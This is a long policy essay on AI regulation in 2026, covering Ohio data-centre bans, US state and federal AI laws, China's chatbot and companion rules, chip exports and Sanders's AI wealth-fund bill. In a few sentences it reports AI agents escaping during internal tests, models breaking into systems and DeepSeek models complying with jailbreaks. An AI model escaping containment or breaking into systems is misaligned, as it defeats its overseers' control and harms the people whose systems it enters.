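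Angela Huffman, who helped to organise a successful ban in Upper Sandusky, says she isn't against AI. Some other opponents of data centres are. Austin Baurichter of Conserve Ohio, the group behind many of the measures, doesn't want any more construction work on data centres anywhere in the world.

The bans will affect frontier AI only slightly for now. A limit of 25 megawatts rules out data centres large enough for frontier training, but Ohio has more than 200 projects planned or under construction, and those with permits will mostly go ahead. A developer that loses one site can look for another, since customers don't notice where a model runs. Suffolk County, by contrast, could stop the Shoreham nuclear plant because its owner had already built it there and could not move it.

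A statewide ban would be harder to avoid. Conserve Ohio wants a constitutional amendment banning data centres that draw more than 25 megawatts, and it had roughly 150,000 signatures by mid-November. It will probably need more than 459,000, according to WVXU's *2026 vote will impact potential ballot issue to ban big data centers* (2026), because the requirement rises with turnout, which was the highest since 1990. The incoming Democratic governor, Amy Acton, promised a conditional moratorium on new construction, a promise Baurichter calls "political doublespeak".

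Other states have used their control of electricity to regulate data centres. A 2025 Texas law lets the grid operator cut off the largest new users in an emergency. This protects households from blackouts and gives data centres a reason to install their own generators, but it doesn't regulate what AI models can do.

The US Senate voted 73 to 25 on 9 November to take up a bill that would direct federal regulators to protect other customers from data centres' energy costs. Senators had introduced the bill in September, before the election, but the results may have helped it advance.

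### What the state laws ask of developers

States have also passed laws on AI itself. The main laws on frontier models require disclosure and are milder than the bills first proposed.

| Measure | What it requires | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio's local bans | Developers must build small data centres or go elsewhere | Buildings |
| Colorado's law of May 2026 | Mainly notices, replacing a stricter act of 2024 | How companies use AI |
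| California's SB 53 (2025) | Large developers publish their safety plans, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers | Frontier models, through disclosure |
| New York's RAISE Act (2025) | Large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours | Frontier models, through disclosure |

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is weaker than the version the legislature passed in June 2025. That version would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated the ban out before she signed the act in December. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill in 2024 that would have required developers to test for catastrophic risks and keep the ability to shut their models down. A year later he signed SB 53, a bill by the same author.

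Disclosure can still change what a developer does. If a company has to publish a safety plan, employees and journalists can notice when it ignores the plan, and a duty to report incidents might have made Google's public sooner. But the act doesn't allow New York to stop a release, and the developer writes its own plan.

Two California bills from 2025 dealt with who should check these plans. AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors, with rules on their independence. SB 813 proposed that the state approve private bodies to certify AI models. Either would help with the White House accord's weakest point, which is that companies choose their own auditors.

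In Utah, the Republican legislator Doug Fiefia proposed a bill much like California's and New York's laws, requiring published safety protocols, incident reports and protection for employees who disclose problems. He withdrew it in 2026 but plans to bring it back.

### Washington tries to override the states

Pre-emption means that a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. AI companies want it because they would rather follow one set of rules than fifty. This is reasonable, especially for small firms, but many supporters of pre-emption have also wanted the federal rules to be weak.

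Congress has so far refused to block state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on them from a budget bill. Republicans tried again in November (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). When this failed too, Trump issued an executive order in December that set up a Justice Department team to sue states over their AI laws and denied some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" ones.

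An executive order cannot repeal a state law, as the privacy group EPIC has argued at every stage. But Colorado rewrote its 2024 act before any court had ruled on lawsuits by the Justice Department and Musk's xAI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC says the new version removed important safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may only have sped up the rewrite, because Colorado's governor had doubted the original act since he signed it, and the legislature had already delayed it once.

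The most serious attempt in Congress to override state AI laws comes from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Their June 2026 draft would have overridden state laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Under the draft, states could not have imposed new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting, which make up most of what California and New York require. Obernolte and Trahan introduced the bill in July as the FRONTIER Act, which covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations.

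On 19 November, 16 days after the election, Trahan published a revised outline. The federal rules would become a minimum, and states could keep stricter ones (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*). Companies would still face different rules in different states, which would largely defeat the purpose of a federal law for them. Matt Schruers, who runs the trade group CCIA, said in December that pre-emption was not an end in itself and that the industry wanted "a harmonized national approach". On the same panel, Fiefia objected even to a three-year override, because "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

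States may well act before Congress does. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more state governments.

### Did fear cause any of this?

Public fear clearly led to the local bans. Worried residents collected signatures and wrote the rules themselves, so no governor could weaken them. In most cases, though, they feared higher bills and living near an unpleasant site. If data centres ran quietly on cheap power, many of these voters might not care what anyone trained inside them.

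The laws on frontier models fit badly with the theory that mass fear drives AI regulation. California and New York passed theirs in 2025, and the Senate rejected pre-emption of state AI laws that July. At the end of that year, only 7 percent of Americans put AI among their top five issues. A few committed legislators, advocacy groups and state officials protecting their own authority explain these results better. In May 2026, Colorado weakened its AI law even though public concern was growing.

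State laws also vary much more than public opinion seems to. Georgia's voters want regulation about as strongly as the country does, and most Republicans nationally want more regulation, but Fiefia still had to withdraw a modest bill in Republican Utah. A legislator can't tell from a poll whether the people who support regulation will remember the vote.

Research on other subjects has found the same gap. *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (Lax and Phillips, 2012) compared opinion and law on 39 policies across the American states and found that the law matched what the majority wanted only about half the time. Opinion had more influence on issues that got a lot of attention. *Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014) looked at nearly 1,800 proposed national policies and found that average citizens had almost no influence independent of the wealthy and organised interest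 groups. Critics replied that the middle class and the rich usually want the same things, so average citizens often get their way.

This research suggests why voters beat the companies over data centres but mostly haven't over frontier models, although none of it was about AI. Voters can see a data centre and vote against it, but few will ever read a developer's safety plan. Public attention to AI tripled in under a year, which should give voters more influence than they had in 2025.

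Trahan's new outline may be the first sign of that influence on frontier policy. The election gave her party the House and a much stronger position against Obernolte's party. Democrats won mainly because of prices, corruption and Trump, but their victory may still give people who fear AI stricter rules.

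## China: state direction of AI, and the race as an argument

American voters banned data centres and changed the balance of Congress in November 2026. Chinese citizens can do neither, because the Communist Party chooses the country's leaders and its censors limit criticism of them. Even so, China has regulated AI products for longer and more strictly than the United States has.

### Registration before release

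China's main rules for chatbots date from July 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates and censors the internet, issued them with six other agencies, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2023). They apply to services for the public in mainland China. AGORA has an English translation, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*.

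Article 4 of *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2024) requires providers to uphold "core socialist values". It forbids content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, damages the country's image, or promotes terrorism or ethnic hatred, as well as pornography and harmful falsehoods. Providers must also take steps to prevent discrimination and respect intellectual property.

A company must pass a security assessment and file its service with the regulator if the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, as almost any popular chatbot could. Cui (2025), in *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges*, counts 64 filed services in December 2023 and 302 a year later. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information* reports 796 by the end of February 2026, each required to display its filing number.

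A 2024 technical standard describes the assessment. The company writes at least 500 questions that its model should refuse, and the model must refuse 95 percent of those in the test. The company also writes at least 500 questions that the model should answer, on subjects such as China's political system and history. The model may refuse no more than 5 percent, so a company can't pass by making its chatbot avoid politics altogether.

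In practice this is pre-release approval, though officials call it "filing", and it has delayed products. Baidu announced its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023 and opened it to everyone at the end of August, two weeks after the rules took effect.

Article 2 leaves a large gap in the rules, though, by exempting companies and research bodies that develop AI without offering it to the public. If a Chinese developer's agents escaped during an internal test, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, these rules would not have required anyone to check the test beforehand. Rules from spring 2026 require organisations to set up ethics committees if their AI work may pose ethical risks. Some high-risk projects also need outside experts, but most of the checking still happens inside the organisation.

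### Influence inside the companies

The Chinese state can also influence developers without a published rule. Companies must allow party members on their staff to form a party branch. In 2021 a state-backed investor bought a "golden share" in ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary, a 1 percent stake that came with the right to appoint one of its three directors.

In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, and The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees could not travel freely because the company held their passports. Neither restriction appeared in a public order, so it is hard to know how many people they affected.

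An AI company that leaves China may still be subject to Chinese government control. Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, moved from China to Singapore before Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025. Within weeks, China's commerce ministry said it would examine whether the sale complied with Chinese rules on exporting technology.

### The end of the custom companions

In April 2026 the CAC and four other agencies issued rules for AI services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional contact, such as virtual friends. The rules took effect on 15 July. They exclude customer service, work assistants, education and research. The full text, which a law firm translated into Japanese in City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), includes these requirements:

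- Providers may not offer minors virtual relatives or partners, and they need a parent's consent before offering children under 14 any other service of this kind.
- After every two hours of continuous use, they must remind users how long they have been talking.
- If a user seems about to attempt suicide, they must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact.
- They may not please users so excessively that the users become dependent and their real relationships suffer.
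- They must send the provincial regulator a safety assessment when they launch a service, and when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly ones.

Many American parents would probably welcome most of this list. Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* notes that American regulators have identified the same risk but acted on it differently, while the Chinese rules target emotional dependency itself, whatever the chatbot says. But the rules also ban "historical nihilism", the party's term for unwelcome accounts of its past, and require training data to fit core socialist values.

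The text allows adults to have virtual friends, but in early July ByteDance and Alibaba announced that they would remove the features that let people create their own characters on Doubao and Qwen, their AI assistants. Tencent had withdrawn a similar feature in June, according to The Next Web's *ByteDance and Alibaba kill custom AI companions as China’s new rules bite* (2026). Doubao's users could read their old conversations until 15 October, after which nobody could recover them.

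Yicai's *ByteDance, Alibaba Rile Users With End to Human-Like AI Agent Features* reports that the companies said they were uncertain about the new rules. They had some reason to be. The Chinese legal scholars 董 and 汪 (2026) argue in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* that the rules need to define their key concepts better and make clear which companies they regulate. When a user invents a character on someone else's model, it isn't obvious who is responsible for what the character does.

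The fines are too small to explain such a drastic response. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) puts the maximum at 200,000 yuan, or about $30,000. But regulators can order a company to stop a service, and ByteDance and Alibaba need official goodwill for everything else they sell. The vague rules probably gave the state more control than a precise ban would have, because the companies gave up a product they might have been able to keep.

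The fear that played a part was officials' fear of emotional dependence and harm to children. Many Chinese parents may share it, but the members of the public who complained loudly were users who wanted to keep their AI companions.

### Why is Chinese opinion so much calmer?

In surveys, people in China are far more positive about AI than people in the West. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025* cites a 2024 Ipsos survey in which 83 percent of Chinese respondents said that AI products had more benefits than drawbacks. The figure was 39 percent in the United States and 36 percent in the Netherlands. In Edelman's 2025 trust survey, 72 percent of people in China said they trusted AI, compared with 32 percent of Americans.

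There are two good reasons to doubt the size of the gap. Ipsos interviewed people online, and it warns that its Chinese sample is more urban, educated and affluent than the population. People may also hide their opinions. When Carter, Carter and Schick (2024) asked Chinese citizens about the Communist Party, more than 90 percent said they supported it. Support fell to between 50 and 70 percent when the survey method hid each person's answer.

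If people concealed doubts about AI to the same extent, concealment could explain roughly half to nearly all of the 44-point gap between China and the United States. They probably conceal less, because criticizing a chatbot is safer than criticizing the party. Still, the party has made AI a national goal, so the subject isn't politically neutral.

Censorship could prevent public fear as well as silence it. In the United States, a victim and a newspaper helped make the 2026 break-ins public. Chinese censors can keep a story like that out of the news, so people wouldn't know there was anything to worry about.

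But censorship doesn't explain why people in other Asian countries are similarly optimistic about AI. In the same Ipsos survey, 80 percent of Indonesians saw more benefits than drawbacks, and Indonesia has contested elections and a freer press than China. Experience seems a better explanation for most of the optimism. In fast-growing economies, many adults have seen incomes rise as new technology arrived, whereas Americans increasingly associate it with lost jobs and rich executives.

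Trust in the government may also help explain the public's calm about AI, but these surveys can't distinguish it from fear of the government. Still, AI has met some opposition. In 2024 a taxi company in Wuhan publicly asked officials to restrict Baidu's driverless taxis because its drivers were losing income.

### What state direction has achieved

State direction has not stopped China from building very capable models. Chinese developers make many of the open-weight models that are only months behind the best closed American ones. This success is not all due to the government. DeepSeek grew out of a private hedge fund, and its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that money had never been the problem, but the embargo on advanced chips was.

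The content rules have somewhat delayed public launches, but they don't restrict training. Beijing's wish to rely on Chinese chips may have held developers back more. Washington cleared Nvidia's H200 chip for sale to China in December 2025, but China didn't allow the sales until the quarter that ended in July 2026, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*. The wait left Chinese developers with less computing power, though it may prove worthwhile if Chinese chipmakers catch up.

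The evidence on safety is worse. When the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek's models in September 2025, the most secure one complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests that used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for the American models. The centre is part of a government that wants customers to buy American, but bias in the test alone is unlikely to explain so large a difference. DeepSeek has released newer models since.

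The same evaluation found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Communist Party claims four times as often as American models did. Together, the results suggest that developers put more effort into political obedience than into preventing misuse, as one would expect from the filing system.

A September 2025 safety framework backed by the Chinese government covers the misuse of AI for weapons and humans losing control of AI, but it isn't binding. All four developers that disclosed break-ins by their models in 2026 were American. Chinese companies may have contained their agents better, tested them less or kept break-ins quiet, and outsiders can't tell which.

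Open weights also limit what the state can control. Someone in Brazil who downloads a Chinese model can retrain it to discuss forbidden history or to help with a cyberattack, and the CAC cannot stop either. So far, state direction seems to have protected the party's authority at home very well, and children to some extent. It has done much less about dangerous capabilities, which matter to the rest of the world.

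### What Washington sells and what it withholds

The United States tries to slow China's progress mainly by restricting its access to chips. It imposed export controls on advanced chips and related equipment in October 2022, according to MERICS's *Artificial Intelligence*. The June order against Anthropic applied the same kind of law to a finished model, but the earlier chip controls matter more to China.

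President Trump loosened the chip controls by allowing H200 sales. The H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's newest chips, and the US government takes 25 percent of the revenue. Since January 2026, officials have judged each application on its merits rather than presuming they will refuse it.

The policy came under attack in November. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive amid allegations about his relationship with an executive at Megaspeed, the Singapore customer suspected of chip smuggling. US intelligence reportedly believes the Megaspeed executive was a spy, which China denies. On 16 November the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in overseas data centres. Beijing threatened countermeasures the next day.

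Three days after the new rule, the House Foreign Affairs Committee published the licensing records for the nearly 880,000 approved chips. Nvidia and its competitor AMD had asked to sell more than 3.4 million to companies with Chinese ties, according to the Associated Press's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). Tencent was approved for all the chips it wanted, while Alibaba was approved for 75,000 of roughly 950,000.

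More than 30 percent of the approved chips were for companies on the Pentagon's list of firms with alleged military links. Chris McGuire, a former US official, called this "astonishing" in Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. Tencent was on the list when officials approved its licences, but Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD were not on it when theirs were approved.

Far fewer chips reached China than officials approved. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200 chips there in the three months to October. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, that is about 80,000 chips, less than a tenth of the total approved for both companies. Nvidia has since stopped the shipments.

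Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that no further restrictions were necessary. He pointed to a "paucity of orders" from China, which he thought was probably many years behind in making its own chips. But Nvidia and AMD applied to sell 3.4 million chips, which suggests that Chinese buyers wanted them. Beijing's preference for domestic chips is probably a better explanation for the weak orders, and that preference could change.

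In December, Nvidia's top lawyer told members of Congress that the company had asked Alibaba and ByteDance to comment on the conditions Washington planned to attach to the sales. He then presented their views to US agencies, according to Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026). The Commerce Department replied that it has long discussed conditions with applicants. It is unclear whether the Chinese companies' suggestions changed anything, but export controls are much less useful if the companies they are meant to restrain help write them.

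### "We can't slow down, because China won't"

The race with China is the Trump administration's main argument against restricting AI. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent argues that American developers must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers are using. Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" at the summit in Shenzhen, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

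The race argument assumes that leading in AI will bring great military and economic power, that China is close behind, and that China would keep going if the United States slowed down. The last assumption is partly right. China makes companies wait before they offer a chatbot to the public, but its published rules don't require a similar wait before they train a more powerful model. Chinese law therefore offers little reassurance to Americans who worry that Beijing would use a pause to catch up.

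How long the United States can delay without losing its lead depends on the size of that lead, which nobody knows precisely. Gould and Bostock estimated that a 60-day wait would cause a four-month delay, which would erase the whole lead if Chinese models are four months behind and a third of it if they are a year behind. Chinese developers also learn from American models, partly through distillation, so slower American progress might slow them too.

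Many safety measures would cause much less delay than that. Reporting incidents and letting outside evaluators into a company barely slow development, and protecting a model's weights from theft helps the United States stay ahead. The race is a serious objection to a long pause by one country, but the administration has used it against much milder rules.

The administration's chip policy also fits awkwardly with its argument that a few months' lead is too important for American companies to wait for safety tests. The policy allows Chinese companies to buy hundreds of thousands of powerful American chips. Supporters of the sales can answer that older American chips keep Chinese companies dependent on American suppliers and take business from Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips. That strategy is coherent, but it accepts some risk to the lead in return for money and influence, and the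 government could accept a similar risk in return for safety.

Some politicians reject the race argument entirely. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House, called in November for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Such a ban would be far easier to defend if China agreed to one too.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

At the White House in September, Xi asked for safeguards to keep AI under human control, while Trump resisted limits, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). Xi's concern may be sincere, but he also had little to lose by asking. China is behind in AI, so it would benefit from a limit that slowed the leading country, much as the Soviet Union would have benefited from its own disarmament proposal in 1946.

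The two governments did agree to set up an AI safety channel, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported. It would let each side tell the other about serious AI incidents. By the November summit they had agreed only in principle to explore how the channel might work, and its scope was still unclear, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. They also agreed to hold regular talks, which Washington calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue and Beijing calls the China-U.S. AI Dialogue.

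A working channel could be valuable if, for example, runaway AI agents broke into a Chinese power company from American servers and officials in Beijing needed to know quickly that it wasn't a deliberate attack. Neither country would have to reveal its best models or slow its research, so the channel avoids the conflict between inspection and secrecy that helped to defeat the Baruch Plan. But a government might hesitate to admit that one of its companies had lost control of a model.

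After the leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. No written statement from the summit included this. His account also varied, from "any military decisions" to "no major military operation". A single drone strike would fall under the broad version but perhaps not the narrow one.

In 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi promised in writing that humans would control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding is broader but commits the two sides to less. It also overlaps with Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons, which the Pentagon had refused to accept nine months earlier.

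Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), the Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting, reports that Xi called for more coordination on AI's safety risks. It doesn't report him raising the new chip restrictions, though it notes that two Chinese ministries opposed them. The presidents planned to meet again in Miami in mid-December. Their trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, and The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that Democrats in the new Congress want much stricter chip controls.

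## The proposal to give the public half of the AI companies

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced a bill on 18 June 2026 to give the American public half of every large AI company in the United States. He did so six days after the government's order took Anthropic's Fable offline. By comparison, the Chinese state has a say in ByteDance through a tiny shareholding.

Senator Bernie Sanders says AI threatens jobs, privacy and mental health, but his bill mainly targets the people who own it. Jacobin's *The Criticisms of Bernie’s AI Wealth Fund Idea Don’t Hold Up* (2026) gives his three reasons for the bill: the companies trained their models on other people's work, voting shares would let the government steer the companies, and the profits could support the public.

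### What the companies would hand over

The U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* covers any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from these businesses:

- developing or selling AI models that took at least 10^25 computing operations to train, a tenth of the threshold in the FRONTIER Act
- AI data centres
- chips and other computing equipment for AI
- advanced robotics

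Each company would issue new shares to the Treasury until the Treasury held half of the total. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million, and someone who had owned 10 percent of it would then own 5 percent. The company would have to do this for every class of share, so founders couldn't protect their control with shares that carry extra votes.

Companies would owe the fund more shares whenever they issued new ones, including shares they gave to staff, although Senator Sanders calls the proposal a one-time tax. A developer that sold $30 billion of new shares to investors would have to give the fund another $30 billion worth. That would make it much more expensive for developers to raise money for chips.

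Companies that also run other businesses would have 90 days to split off their AI work, although corporate break-ups usually take a year or more. Google, for example, would have to separate its models from its search engine. Firms in other lines of business could not own an AI company either. Read literally, this rule would force Amazon to give up its stake in Anthropic.

Critics told The Center Square that the bill would drive AI companies offshore. The bill would still tax most American companies that moved their headquarters abroad but kept the same owners or managers. It would do much less to stop someone from founding a new AI company in London.

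### Votes, board seats and cheques

A new seven-member body, the Independent Commission for Democratic AI, would manage the shares. The president would choose its members from lists that the Senate majority leader and the House speaker drew up, and the Senate would confirm them. No more than four members could belong to the same party.

The commission would cast the fund's votes and fill as many board seats as the fund's shares allowed. Its goals would be worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. Directors it appointed could put these goals ahead of profit, and other shareholders could not sue them for it. With exactly half the votes, the commission could block a proposal, but it could not pass one if everyone else voted against it. Because many small shareholders never vote, the commission would usually win.

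One clause could undermine the senator's aim of letting the public slow AI down. It bars the commission from using its votes to coordinate how rival companies compete. The clause is presumably meant to prevent a cartel, but it might also prevent the commission from asking every developer to pause at the same time. An owner with half of every developer would be unusually well placed to help one that slowed down alone, as Anthropic did in the autumn. An exemption for safety measures would fix the clause.

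In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, Sen. Bernie Sanders's office bases its $7 trillion estimate on current share prices. Congress could spend 5 percent of the fund each year, or $350 billion. Dividing that equally among everyone in the country would give each person just over $1,000, but would leave nothing at first for the health care, education and housing that the bill also mentions.

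The companies probably wouldn't pay that much. The fund could not sell its shares, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), so the money would have to come from dividends. The senator acknowledged that many AI firms are not profitable. Private shareholders would receive the same dividends as the fund, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion in total to reach that amount. If they paid out 1 percent of their value, which is close to the recent average for large American companies, the fund would get $70 billion, or about $200 a person.

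His office also says that the companies, not the government, would bear the losses if share prices fell. This is misleading because a fund that owned half of the companies would bear half of any fall in their value, even though the government would have paid nothing for the shares.

### Does the public have a claim?

Leddy reports in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity* that Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute objects to Sanders citing Norway's and Alaska's funds as models. Norway and Alaska built those funds from natural resources their governments already owned or controlled, he argues, but the US government doesn't own the AI companies.

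The senator argues that AI draws on humanity's collective knowledge. This is a reasonable argument for making developers pay for what they used, though it would favor paying writers and artists more than everyone else. It applies poorly to companies that make chips or robots.

The proposal also has a legal problem. Stanciuc (2026), in *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*, mentions objections about property rights. When Congress took over privately owned fissile material in 1946, it compensated the owners. The senator's bill offers no compensation because it classifies the transfer as a tax. The courts would have to decide whether Congress can tax away half of a company.

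### A bill that won't pass, and a smaller idea that might

Roll Call wrote in June that the bill was unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. Democrats won both chambers in November, but not by enough to override a veto from President Trump. The bill will also expire with the old Congress in January, so Sanders would have to reintroduce it. On 2 December he called AI a "national emergency" in a Senate speech, according to The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI to Be a “National Emergency”*.

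The bill lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk as supporters of an AI wealth fund, but this exaggerates how much they agree with the senator. OpenAI did propose a "Public Wealth Fund". Fortune (2026) reported that companies would donate shares to it and that some people in the industry expected stakes of 1 to 5 percent. Musk had suggested government cheques, which do not require the public to own anything.

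Trump likes the idea of smaller stakes. In June he told reporters that he would meet AI companies to discuss giving pieces of them to the public, which would become "a partner". His administration had already struck 30 deals for stakes in companies, including Intel and U.S. Steel, worth $27 billion in total. That is less than half a percent of what the senator's fund would hold. In *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers*, Schena (2026) points out that nobody has set aside the income from these stakes for any particular purpose. If the government bought AI shares this way, no existing rule would direct the income to people who had lost their jobs to AI.

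### What 69 percent support means

The polling firm Verasight surveyed 1,690 adults on 18 and 19 June, just as the bill came out. Its *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) split them at random to test whether the senator's name affected their answers. Among the 849 who read that "a Senator" wanted AI companies to transfer half their stock to a publicly owned fund, 69 percent were in favour, compared with 64 percent of the 841 who read that the senator was Bernie Sanders.

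A five-point gap between groups of this size could easily be due to chance. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) found a larger drop among Republicans, from 59 percent to 48 percent, as one would expect for a left-wing senator.

The survey question only let people support or oppose the proposal. Another question, on whether they trusted the government or Anthropic more to judge a model's safety, let them say they didn't know enough, and 56 percent did. Many of them probably had no firm view on stock transfers either. In the group that didn't see the senator's name, 48 percent supported the idea only "somewhat". The question about the proposal also didn't mention the board seats, the corporate break-ups or the effect on pension funds that own these shares.

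The survey is good evidence that most Americans, including many Republicans, don't find the idea outrageous, but it can't show how many would still support the proposal after a year of advertisements against it. Even People's Policy Project's *Popularist Public Ownership* (2026), which argues that Democrats should campaign on nationalisation, says polls are usually a poor way to find a new policy that could win an election.

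Verasight also found that 81 percent of respondents would let the federal government block an AI system "if it is found to pose a risk". Every useful model poses some risk, and Verasight didn't specify how much would justify a block or who would decide. At the time of the survey, the government was keeping Fable offline without publishing its evidence. A respondent could support giving the government this power and still object to its use against Fable.

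### An owner with $700 billion to lose

If a regulator ordered developers to pause for safety and AI share prices fell by 10 percent, the fund would lose $700 billion, twice its planned annual payout. The next payment would shrink by about $100 a person, and politicians who had promised the money would have a reason to oppose the pause.

A pause could also protect the fund, since an AI disaster would lower share prices. But if a disaster would halve the fund's value, a pause that cost $700 billion would pay for itself only if it cut the chance of disaster by at least 20 percentage points. A regulator concerned about the victims would order a pause for a much smaller reduction in that risk.

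Security expert Bruce Schneier and data scientist Nathan Sanders agree with Senator Bernie Sanders about the danger of concentrated wealth but prefer other remedies. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, expect the fund's managers to promote chip sales, at home and abroad, as eagerly as private investors do. They put Nvidia's value at about $5 trillion, so half of the company would make up more than a third of the fund. The government already has a smaller conflict of interest of this kind, because it takes a share of the revenue from H200 chip sales to China.

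They also cite Norway as a warning, saying that its fund's large stakes in oil companies have not made those companies greener and that dependence on oil has kept the government from doing more on climate. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Norway's fund invests abroad and usually owns only a small percentage of each company, so it has little power over them. The country's dependence on oil comes mostly from taxes and from direct state ownership of fields and companies. Norway also introduced a carbon tax in 1991, which shows that a government can restrain an industry that brings it a lot of money.

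The American government isn't a neutral regulator even now, because it taxes the companies' profits. If a 10 percent fall in share prices reflected lower future profits, the Treasury could lose up to about $370 billion in corporate tax over time, at the current rate of 21 percent. Owning half of the companies would roughly triple the government's financial interest in their success. Sanders and Schneier would rather tax data centres' energy use or the use of AI models. That would create a milder version of the same conflict of interest, since the government would earn more when people used more AI.

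### Ways to reduce the conflict

The senator's bill addresses part of the problem by not making a higher share price one of the commission's goals. But Congress would still spend the payouts, and the bill doesn't create a safety regulator. Supporters of public ownership could change the design in several ways.

| Design | Does the public share the profits? | Who can act on safety? | Government's loss on its shares if prices fall 10% |
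|---|---|---|---|
| The senator's bill | Yes | The commission, through votes and board seats | $700 billion |
| The same fund with a separate regulator | Yes | The regulator, under its own law | $700 billion |
| Non-voting shares | Yes | Nobody, without another law | $700 billion |
| A golden share limited to safety | No | Whoever holds the veto | Almost nothing |

Congress created a separate regulator for nuclear safety in 1974. A separate AI regulator would not have to defend the fund's investments. But the president would probably appoint the leaders of both the regulator and the fund, and the members of Congress who set the regulator's budget would also spend the fund's money.

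Non-voting shares would stop officials from running the companies, but they would not affect the $700 billion loss. They would also defeat one of the senator's main purposes, which is to give the public a way to say no.

With a golden share, the government would have little money at stake. It already has one in U.S. Steel, obtained in 2025 in return for approving the company's sale to a Japanese rival. That September, U.S. Steel dropped a plan to wind down work at an Illinois plant after the commerce secretary reportedly threatened to use the share's veto. He was protecting jobs, which shows why a safety veto would need to be narrowly defined. Otherwise, a president could block a model because he disliked its answers.

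A law on pre-release approval could do the same job more openly, with published standards and a right of appeal. If the public also wants a share of the profits, non-voting shares or taxes could provide it. Some conflict would remain, but officials would have fewer private ways to act on it.

### Would public ownership hurt innovation and free speech?

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute opposes both full nationalisation and smaller government stakes. He argues that people learn through competition which ideas work, and that officials who co-owned AI companies would end up choosing which firms and technical approaches to support. He prefers broad taxes and general rules.

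State investment doesn't always prevent innovation. Taiwan's government supplied nearly half of TSMC's original capital, and the company became the world's leading maker of advanced chips. But the government paid for its shares, and the other investors knew the terms when they joined. The senator's bill would take shares from people who invested on different terms, and future investors might reasonably worry that Congress would do it again.

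In *Who should own AI?*, Khanna (2026) accepts that state-owned labs might build safer AI but expects it to be slower and less capable. People who want to slow frontier AI may see that as a benefit. Khanna also argues that the case for state ownership is strongest for the most capable models and much weaker for chips and data centres. The senator's bill would treat all three the same way.

Thierer's worry about freedom is harder to answer. DeHaven points out that the government already buys from AI companies, investigates them and can prosecute them. If it also owned half of them, a president would have even more ways to reward friends and punish critics. The senator himself said he had no great confidence that Trump would do the right thing with a public stake, according to Common Dreams.

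Under the protections in his bill, the commission would have to publish its votes every quarter, and the president could remove a member only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The limit on removals may not hold, because in 2025 the Supreme Court let Trump remove members of several independent commissions while they challenged their dismissals.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon illustrates how the proposal could limit companies' speech. If a government commission had chosen half of Anthropic's directors, the company might never have made the public criticism of the government that led to the retaliation Judge Lin ruled on.

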